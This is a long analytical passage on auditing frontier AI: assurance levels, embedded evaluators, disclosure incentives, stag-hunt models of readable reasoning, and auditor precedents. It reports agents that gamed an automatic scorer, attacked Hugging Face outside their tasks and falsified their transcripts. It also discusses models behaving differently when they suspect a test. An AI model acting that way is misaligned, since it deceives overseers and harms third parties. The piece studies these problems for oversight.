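| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware attestation | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

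At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but still assume that the company isn't deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would gain from more auditing, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

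METR's Frontier Risk Report seems to fall between the first two levels. It drew on raw traces and internal information from four companies, but METR put a researcher inside only one of them to test its monitoring software.

Brundage and colleagues also want each opinion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Under that rule, METR's opinion would have needed to be reviewed again as soon as a participating company built a model that could reason at length without writing its reasoning down. A company's culture may need review only once or twice a year, while software should continuously monitor model behaviour for changes.

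For the drug regulator, an AAL-2 audit would be a clear improvement on A's own assurances. The auditor would check that the model it examined was the one A had deployed. But the regulator would also need the audit to cover medical judgement, because even a confident opinion about cyberattacks or training runs would barely affect how much the regulator should trust conclusions about the four patients' livers.

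### Reconstructing what OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the incident, and two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

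METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including how the agents had collaborated and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents that started the cooperation had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and the attack grew out of this. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked,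 and they joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Activity logs alone could have shown the attack, but probably not that the agents knew they were exceeding their tasks.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluators' access produces useful results. The July investigation shows why that's a fair question. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that would tend to overrepresent agents that took part in the attack. After METR pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the main board.

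The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators had a little over 90% of that activity. Checks like this give readers a reason to think that a developer's selection hasn't left out much.

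The agents had also tried to corrupt the evidence. They researched ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one command that wasn't what it appeared to be. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents doing the analysis also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about.

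About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on Sol, so METR was partly relying on a model to assess its own conduct. METR acknowledges that it couldn't rule out that Sol had lied. A model from another developer might have been a more independent analyst, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's model read its raw traces. The investigators also couldn't question the internal research model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had deactivated it. These weaknesses affect the account of what agents were thinking more than the counts of agents, which the investigators could check in several ways.

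### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions before release since GPT-4. After the July incident, developers promised to go further by embedding evaluators in their companies. On 9 September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic had also declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

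In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them will examine alignment and monitoring:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
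- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It will have raw traces and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

The fourth, Goodfire, will study model internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

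Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

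The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to start the programme. (OpenAI presents it as meeting its commitments under a White House accord.)

The restrictions matter more for some questions than others. METR can learn a lot about a training run from its records without reading staff messages. Apollo's question about internal use is harder to answer this way, because employees may have noticed odd behaviour that no monitor flagged. An approved list could also discourage the employees an auditor most needs to hear from.

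### Who controls what evaluators publish

Before these agreements, evaluators and developers had argued over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays an account from two people familiar with the talks that, until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what reviewers published. Yet in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that the company should not edit reviewers' main findings before publication, and OpenAI had taken a similar position.

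Both companies feared that reports could expose trade secrets or that embedded reviewers could take those secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to ban reviewers from working at two developers at once. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve entire reports, and that reviewers could disclose any large cuts.

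These worries are reasonable, since a small number of evaluators work with several competing companies. But terms that protect secrets can also hide bad news. Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lets OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

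Transluce has editorial control, subject to similar redactions, and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seems to be the most damaging restriction in any of these agreements, because the model behind most of the July attack was an internal research model, and under these terms Transluce could not have publicly reported what that model did.

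The timing of publication also gives developers some influence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. For other findings, the delay should have a fixed limit, because a relying party may be using the model in the meantime.

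Evaluators may also soften their own reports. In its account of the July incident, METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI limited that report to 30 raw reasoning excerpts, so METR paraphrased others. Readers can't check those paraphrases against the originals and have to trust METR's reading.

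When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. Auditors should also be able to say publicly that they declined to assess a model. Apollo Research lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models it has examined, but states that it declined to give a formal assessment. Without that statement, customers might have taken Apollo's involvement as approval.

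### Models that recognise a test

Even an auditor with excellent access learns little if the model behaves differently during the audit. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI found that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. Such awareness is now common. In the UK AI Security Institute's pre-launch test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

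Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of an auditor's 1,000 runs, only 40 runs show its ordinary behaviour, and the auditor should expect to see two cases of misbehaviour instead of 50. This is a worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it or carry on as usual, but the auditor wouldn't know whether the model had changed its behaviour.

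Raw traces help auditors compare runs that mention a test with runs that don't. They don't solve the problem, because models may suspect they are being tested without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this in translated activations.

More realistic tests can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but they may be more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after incidents in outside testers' environments, the company asked all outside testers of unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to agree to precautions.

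Auditors can also study what models did outside tests. Apollo plans to do this by looking for subversion during OpenAI's internal use, and the regulator could similarly ask an auditor to sample analyses that A's model had already written for paying customers. This sampling would at least avoid artificial prompts that models can recognize as tests.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well. The agents in the July incident knew a scorer would assess them, and they attacked a real company to find out how to satisfy it. An auditor who assumed models hide their worst behaviour during tests would have been wrong in that case.

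### Whether audits change what developers do

The best evidence on outside evaluations comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

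For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a model change, new safeguard or access restriction, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure doesn't show that developers ignored those findings. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, or avoid crediting an outsider for legal or commercial reasons. Evaluators might also have reported a problem privately and seen the company fix it before they published. Still, someone deciding whether to rely on a model can't assume a developer has made repairs that nobody can see. If an auditor found that A's model often overlooked liver injuries, and A said nothing, the regulator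 would have to assume that the fault remained.

Audits can have effects other than fixing a model, and this count would miss them. OpenAI released more transcripts to METR, which made the July investigation far more complete. According to NPR, a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs, energy and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. The drug regulator can already require a pharmaceutical company to answer an adverse finding and check that the company has acted, whereas an auditor of A's model usually can't make A answer.

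## Why shared checks may not arise by default

An AI developer might answer its auditors' questions voluntarily. Customers want reliable models, so a developer that has one gains by proving it. Economists have shown that this motive can lead almost every firm in a market to disclose without regulation.

### The case that developers will disclose unprompted

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out the argument. Suppose developers' quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, they can prove it for free, and buyers pay each developer an amount equal to the quality they expect. If nobody discloses, buyers pay everyone the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Buyers then know that the silent developers are below 0.5 and pay them the average of that group, 0.25, so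 everyone above 0.25 discloses too. This "unravelling" continues until only the worst developers stay silent.

If disclosure costs 0.2, the process stops earlier. A developer of quality *t* keeps *t* − 0.2 if it discloses. If it joins the silent developers below it, it gets their average quality, *t*/2. The cut-off is where the two are equal:

*t* − 0.2 = *t*/2, so *t* = 0.4

Developers below 0.4 stay silent, and buyers pay them 0.2. But the other 60% disclose, so a regulator knows that any silent developer is in the bottom 40%.

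Developers do seem to offer proof voluntarily when it takes little effort and reveals little sensitive information. OpenAI published a Lean proof with its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though nobody made them do so. Audits are a less clear example. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But they agreed after signing a White House accord, so government pressure may have mattered more than pressure from customers, although *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

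### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling requires buyers who can check what developers disclose. If A can claim a quality of 0.9 whatever its model is like, so can every other developer, and buyers go back to paying them all 0.5. Claims about reasoning are hard to check. Davies and Bearman note that developers base their monitorability disclosures mainly on private tests, which outsiders struggle to replicate.

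Buyers also have to treat silence as bad news, which is harder when some developers have a good excuse. Suppose disclosure is free, but security rules or contracts prevent half of all developers from disclosing, whatever their quality. The worst of the others can now hide among them. The cut-off is where a developer's quality equals the average of everyone who is silent:

*t* = (1 + *t*²) / (2(1 + *t*)), so *t* ≈ 0.41

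The other developers disclose only if they are above 0.41, and buyers pay 0.41 for a silent developer that may be worth nothing.

A more basic problem in the drug case is that the regulator isn't A's customer. The pharmaceutical company pays for the analysis and wants the drug approved. It may therefore prefer a model that writes persuasive analyses to one that is easy to check, unless the regulator rejects analyses without evidence.

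Disclosure can also help rivals, which raises its cost. In the earlier example, the cut-off for disclosing is twice the cost, so at a cost of 0.5 even the best developer stays silent.

### What readable reasoning costs a developer

If a developer discloses its model's raw traces, rivals could use them to train their own models, because the traces show how the model worked through a problem as well as what it concluded. The better the model, the more useful its traces are to rivals. According to the unravelling argument, the developers with the best models should disclose first, but they also have the most to lose from disclosing their traces.

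Preventing distillation isn't the only reason for secrecy. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from supervision pressure, and that preventing distillation was secondary. Presumably OpenAI feared that customers' complaints about embarrassing passages would lead it to penalise such passages in training, creating the risk of concealment described earlier. That is a good reason not to publish traces, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor who would keep them confidential and has no influence over training.

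Readable reasoning may also make a model slower or more expensive. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes recurrent depth, the looped design that OpenAI reportedly used in part of GPT-6 Astra. The design needs less computing power for each prompt, which is appealing when many businesses complain about the price of the best models, but some of the reasoning never appears in words. Several experts in the article worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

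When a developer keeps its models' reasoning readable, others benefit too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, calls readable reasoning both a private good and a public good, and expects developers to sacrifice too much of it by default. Shared standards have the same problem. Suppose a public test of medical reasoning would cost $3 million to build and would be worth $1 million to each of five developers. All five would gain if they split the cost, but none would build it alone, and each would rather the other four paid.

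Developers do have some private reasons to keep their models' reasoning readable. Mowshowitz points out that a company that can't monitor its own agents may not be able to use or sell them. Some developers are also discussing joint testing. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. These motives should stop developers from abandoning readable reasoning altogether, but developers may still preserve less of it than outsiders need.

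### Conclusions that developers and users don't want

Even a developer that pays for good checks may dislike its model's conclusions. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber (2026) hopes that trustworthy AI advisers would warn governments and companies against letting AI improve itself without control. But developers have an incentive to use training on human ratings to remove any concerns about AI development from their models.

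Goldhaber argues from incentives and gives no example of a developer doing this. It would be hard to spot from outside. If raters consistently gave low marks to answers that criticised AI companies, the model would stop writing such answers, even if nobody at the company intended it.

Asking a rival's model would help with some of this bias, because B has no reason to train its assistant to overlook the faults of A's model. But A and B both want to sell AI to drug companies and regulators, so neither has much reason to build a model that says AI isn't ready for safety analyses. Cross-checking between rivals is therefore more likely to catch bias towards one company than bias towards the whole industry.

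Users can also push models away from the truth. Goldhaber wants an AI adviser to behave like a doctor, who serves a patient's health rather than the patient's wishes and also has duties to the public. A sycophantic adviser tells users what they want to hear. Suppose A trains its model on customers' ratings, and drug companies rate analyses 4.5 out of 5 on average when they find no added risk and 3.5 when they do, regardless of the evidence. Training will push the model towards finding no added risk. A developer that refused to train on these ratings would have a more honest model but might lose customers to A.

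### When assurance is enough

Suppose developers A and B both want to keep their models' reasoning readable, but each worries that the other will stop. Each cell in the table below gives A's payoff, then B's. A developer gets *x* if it drops readable reasoning while its rival keeps it.

| | B keeps reasoning readable | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps reasoning readable** | 4, 4 | 1, *x* |
| **A drops it** | *x*, 1 | 2, 2 |

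If *x* is 3, this is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. A does best by doing whatever B does: it gets 4 instead of 3 for keeping its reasoning readable if B does, and 2 instead of 1 for dropping it if B drops it. If A thinks B will keep its reasoning readable with probability *p*, A should do the same when

4*p* + (1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ ½

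Evidence about B can therefore solve the problem. If an auditor assures both A and B that the other's reasoning is still readable, neither has any reason to change.

If *x* is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between programs described earlier. Each developer gains 1 by dropping readable reasoning, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 4. Assurance doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will keep readable reasoning still gains by dropping its own. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than 1 for dropping readable reasoning.

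Davies and Bearman write that most leading developers appear to value monitorability, but that each may hesitate to make the sacrifices it requires without assurance that its competitors will do the same. They seem to be describing a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice only if the others cooperate too. They argue that shared disclosure would give developers this assurance.

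Assurance is harder to get with more developers. Suppose there are six companies, and cooperation fails if any one of them defects. If each of A's five rivals is 85% likely to keep its reasoning readable, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is only 44%, below the 50% that A needs. Similarly, in a comment in Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), Micah Carroll of OpenAI welcomed voluntary slowdowns in AI development but said it was hard to rely on every company to make them.

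### Whether fragmentation changes the game

Goldhaber worries that different models will give their users conflicting advice about risk. Some groups would listen to cautious models while others raced ahead, which would "turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma". Goldhaber's example is the race to build more powerful AI, but the argument also applies to readable reasoning.

It is only partly right. If fragmentation just makes A less sure of what B will do, it lowers *p*. Both developers may then drop readable reasoning, but they are still in a stag hunt, and better information could lead them to restore it. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if *x* rises above 4.

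Disagreement among customers could cause that. A developer that drops readable reasoning loses business if every customer insists on it, but if half of them follow advisers who say it doesn't matter, the developer can win those customers with a cheaper model. One such developer is enough to prevent cooperation. For example, if *x* is 5 for B and 3 for A, B will drop readable reasoning whatever A does, and A's best response is to drop it too.

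Goldhaber proposes bringing the different views together through institutions, such as structured debate and improved scientific institutions. These might help when the disagreement is about facts, but they would help less when two groups agree on the size of a risk and differ in how much risk they will accept.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI released Astra even though it had reported a decline in monitorability. The release is the best available test of whether disclosure protects readable reasoning, and Davies and Bearman concede that it suggests damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to protect such reasoning.

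At first sight, OpenAI behaved like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. There is no sign that it was responding to a rival that had abandoned readable reasoning first, and it had strong commercial reasons to release its best model. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition and profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock-market listings, although OpenAI said it would not go public this year.

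But OpenAI may have thought it was still cooperating. Pachocki said the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI could presumably have taken the looped design further, so it seems to have given up some efficiency to keep reasoning in words. It also had other reasons to think Astra was safe to release. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. These reasons are weaker than they look because some of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned comes from reading its chain of thought, as Mowshowitz notes.

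OpenAI's staff also talked as though they were in a stag hunt. Within hours of the first press report about Astra's architecture, Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". That fear makes sense in a stag hunt, where a developer that wrongly believes its rival has defected will defect too. Two other OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, called on leading developers to commit jointly to keeping their models monitorable.

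In Astra's system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. The card doesn't give the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell when OpenAI has reached it, and rivals can't rely much on the promise.

Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who considers readable reasoning so fragile that any strategy built on it will eventually fail. If he is right, the table's payoff of 4 for keeping reasoning readable together should be lower, and if it fell below 3, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that, with no long-term replacement, people shouldn't break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail. Shavit's answer seems right for now, but it also means any agreement to protect readable reasoning may not last long.

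We can't tell from one release which game developers are playing. But Pachocki no longer seems to think that voluntary disclosure is enough. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls for mandatory safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

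### How the wrong tool could keep people's trust

Even if developers supply tools for checking reasoning, people may not adopt the best one. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes "trust lock-in", in which people come to rely on tools that don't deserve their trust and then find them hard to replace. Someone with an agenda might present a manipulative tool as neutral, but Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool would arrive early and that its popularity and people's trust in it would then reinforce each other. Commercial incentives could make the tool recommend itself and disparage its rivals.

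An established tool can also become the standard for judging new ones. Suppose B's assistant is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions about drug safety, and a new tool is right on 95%, with unrelated errors. The regulator has no answer key, so it scores the new tool by how often it agrees with B's assistant. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 81.5%

A mere copy of B's assistant would score 100%. The regulator would reject the better tool and think it had been careful.

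Lock-in may be uncommon. Where outcomes arrive quickly, as in forecasting, a newcomer can build a track record that anyone can read. AI makes it cheaper to build a competing tool, although Forethought worries that this will also help irresponsible developers catch up. Developers replace their models every few months, so users are more likely to get stuck with a company than with a particular model.

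Forethought doubts that developing such tools early, rather than waiting until they are better, makes bad lock-in more likely. Some tool will have the advantage of being first in any case, and it may come from a careless developer if careful ones wait.

### When nobody can tell that a tool is wrong

Powerful AI tools could steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone, including the tools' developers, being able to tell. Forethought calls this "epistemic misalignment". The cause, described earlier, is that a tool trained without correct answers may learn to sound right instead of being right. One of Forethought's examples is a society that hands the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreats conscious ones.

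Developers could use AI systems to judge the answers that people can't, but someone would then have to check those systems' judgments. Forethought asks how anyone could ensure that errors in the first systems shrink instead of growing. Suppose each generation of a tool learns from the one before and adds errors on 2% of questions. The total never exceeds 4% if each generation also corrects half of the errors it inherits, but it reaches 20% after ten generations if none are corrected. The early generations would look almost equally good in both cases, and without correct answers to compare against, nobody could tell which was happening.

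This danger is greater for some tools than others. Forethought worries most about conceptual research, and less about forecasting, which developers can test against events. It also expects most tools to become fairly useful before this problem arises, because they can rely on the underlying models' generally sensible judgement. A tool the regulator uses to find relevant studies is probably safe in this respect, but one it uses to decide how much liver risk is acceptable may not be.

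### The danger of a single shared foundation

One answer to fragmentation is to have every AI system reason from the same facts. Goldhaber finds this promising and suggests giving AI systems a shared body of knowledge that people can inspect. But an error in that shared knowledge could spread to everyone and remove the disagreement that might have exposed it.

Suppose ten national regulators each have to decide whether twelve weeks is long enough for liver damage to appear.

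| | Ten separate tools, each with a 5% chance of error | One shared source with a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of regulators that get it wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one gets it wrong | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten get it wrong | Practically zero | 1% |

The shared source is better on average, and it lets someone correct a mistake once for everyone. But when it is wrong, no regulator disagrees, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for the mistake. It would also be an attractive target, because a drug company that corrupted one entry could mislead all ten regulators.

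The comparison overstates the protection that separate models provide, because existing models share many errors. That makes the remaining differences more valuable. What the regulators share also matters. If they pool the trial data and past cases of liver injury but draw their own conclusions with different models, a regulator whose model indicates that twelve weeks is too short can show the other nine the cases in which damage appeared later.

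## Building institutions that make checks credible

A regulator that can't examine developer A's model will probably rely on an auditor that can. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that criticises the model harshly may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by assessors they select. This is slightly exaggerated, because government institutes also test some models, but it describes most audits so far.

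Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged companies probably had more business at stake.

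### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to send a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hires its auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's air and water.

The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

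The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system, which ran for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced "back-checks", typically ten days after the original visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

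The engineers also back-checked some factories that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. The share of readings just below the limit was 73% in the auditors' reports and 19% in the back-checks.

Across all pollutants, the compliance rate auditors reported under the old system was 29 percentage points higher than the rate found in back-checks. The new system cut that gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

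Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. This finding also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to earlier psychological research, that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial.

The factories under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of the factories.

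The researchers made all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

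### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors invented readings even though they were certified professionals who risked losing their licences. An AI scheme that licenses auditors but lets developers choose and pay them would closely resemble the old Gujarat system, so relying on the licence alone would be unwise.

Back-checks are harder to copy in AI. An engineer can take a second sample from the same chimney and compare the two numbers. Similarly, a second team could repeat some of an auditor's tests on an AI model, using a hash of the weights to confirm it was the same model. This would work for a finding such as "the model overlooked liver injuries in 12 of 200 old analyses", but much less well for interviews with staff or for an opinion that a company's safeguards are adequate.

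Suppose back-checkers re-examine 20% of audits and always recognise a false one. Under the deterrence formula from the Trader experiment, lying doesn't pay if an auditor loses at least four times as much when caught as it gains by lying. If the back-checkers recognise only half of the false audits they re-examine, the loss has to be at least nine times the gain. Audits that are hard to repeat therefore need more back-checks or heavier penalties.

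Random assignment also requires a pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier AI developer, and several already work with more than one developer. After excluding those with a conflict of interest, only one or two might be left.

Changing who pays auditors may not be enough either, because their need for access can influence them as much as money does. METR has admitted that it drafted one report differently because it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. To remove that pressure, a scheme would have to stop developers from refusing their assigned auditor.

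Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The reduction in pollution seems least certain to carry over, because it depended on a regulator that could shut a factory down, and few bodies have comparable power over an AI developer.

### Public logs of website certificates

The web offers a precedent for holding certifiers to account without changing how they are chosen or paid. A browser confirms that it has reached a bank's real website by checking a certificate, a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Browsers trusted several hundred authorities, and any of them could vouch for any site, so one careless authority put everyone at risk.

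In August 2011, attackers used a false google.com certificate from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to intercept the connections of users in Iran. Laurie reports in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known about a breach for more than a month. Investigators found at least 531 false certificates, but DigiNotar's records were incomplete, so nobody may ever know the full number. Some Dutch government services depended on DigiNotar, and when its certificates stopped working, people in the Netherlands temporarily couldn't buy or sell cars.

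Laurie and others at Google responded with certificate transparency, a system of public logs that operators can only add to. Each log is a Merkle tree, the structure that would let developer A prove that nobody had edited its records. An authority submits each new certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, in which the log's operator promises to add the certificate within a set period. The browser checks for that timestamp when it connects to the site. Google had first wanted authorities to wait for proof that the certificate was in the log, but they refused because this could have taken hours or days.

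Nobody has to trust the company that runs a log. Anyone can check that today's log includes everything in yesterday's. If an operator showed one version to browsers and another to website owners, its signatures on the two versions would expose it. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* records that Izenpe, a Spanish operator, accidentally produced two versions of its log and lost its status as an operator.

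The logs don't show whether a certificate is genuine, but Google can tell for google.com because it knows which certificates it asked for. A false certificate can still do harm before somebody notices it, but the authority that issued it can no longer keep it secret.

In 2015 Google used the logs to show that an internal investigation by the certificate authority Symantec was incomplete. Symantec had admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the site owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec investigated again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for sites that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016 (Google, 2015). The major platforms eventually stopped trusting Symantec.

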